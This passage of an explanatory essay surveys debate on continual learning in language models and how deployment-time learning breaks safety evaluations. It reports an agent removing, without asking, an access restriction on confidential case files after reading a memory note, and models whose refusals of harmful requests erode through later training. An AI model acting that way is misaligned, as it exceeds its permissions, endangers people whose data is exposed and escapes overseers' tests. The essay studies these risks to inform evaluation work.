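These stores let agents keep some skills, but researchers disagree about how much is still missing. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. That August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seems. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports both views and a prediction by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues described continual learning as an open problem, though they tested only systems that keep their experience in context or in notes.

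Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that size and pretraining have greatly reduced interference but not removed it. He considers cumulative learning the bigger problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, while a language model may learn a new field less efficiently than we would expect given how much related knowledge it has. Notes and retrieval help, but only a limited amount of text fits in a model's context. The experiments on large pretrained models mostly support his view of interference, although Luo and colleagues' visual reasoning models still forgot a good deal.

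The disagreement is partly about what a model can learn from text in its context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model reading its context mostly recombines concepts it already has, and that forming new ones may require changes to the weights. Steven Byrnes, quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, goes further and argues that an AI could not invent one new field after another while keeping centuries of unfamiliar knowledge only in its context. He doubts that language models could do it even if their weights were updated.

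Less ambitious work may not need any of this. Li and colleagues found that written skills helped most in fields that pretraining probably covers poorly, so text can fill gaps in pretraining. Nathan Lambert, another researcher quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. Lampinen also says continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal.

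### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Lasting learning would also make safety tests less informative. Developers normally test a model once its weights are final, and users get those same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant that trains on its conversations. Users who object to its refusals often have good reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model in use.

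Later learning changes the same weights as safety training, so it can erase the effects of that training too, as happened when Zheng and colleagues' chat model stopped refusing harmful requests. An agent that keeps learning after release could also learn dangerous material that was filtered out of its pretraining data, if it comes across that material in its work.

Changes stored as text are easier to manage than changes to weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers can read and filter text changes, and can delete an agent's memories if the agent drifts too far from the version they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly argues that anyone can delete a harmful document, but no reliable method exists for removing a harmful pattern from weights.

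Text can still change an agent's behaviour after testing. In one example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had a note from an earlier job in which it deleted a temporary file. In all ten runs with this note, it acted unsafely on a later job by removing, without asking first, a step that restricted access to confidential case files. A test of the model alone would not include the note, and a reviewer who read the note might see nothing wrong. Text is also easy to copy, so a bad lesson can spread to other agents.

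Testers could give a model an invented memory before release, but months of real work are hard to imitate. They could also retest the agent periodically while it is in use, but this would cost more and still leave gaps between tests.
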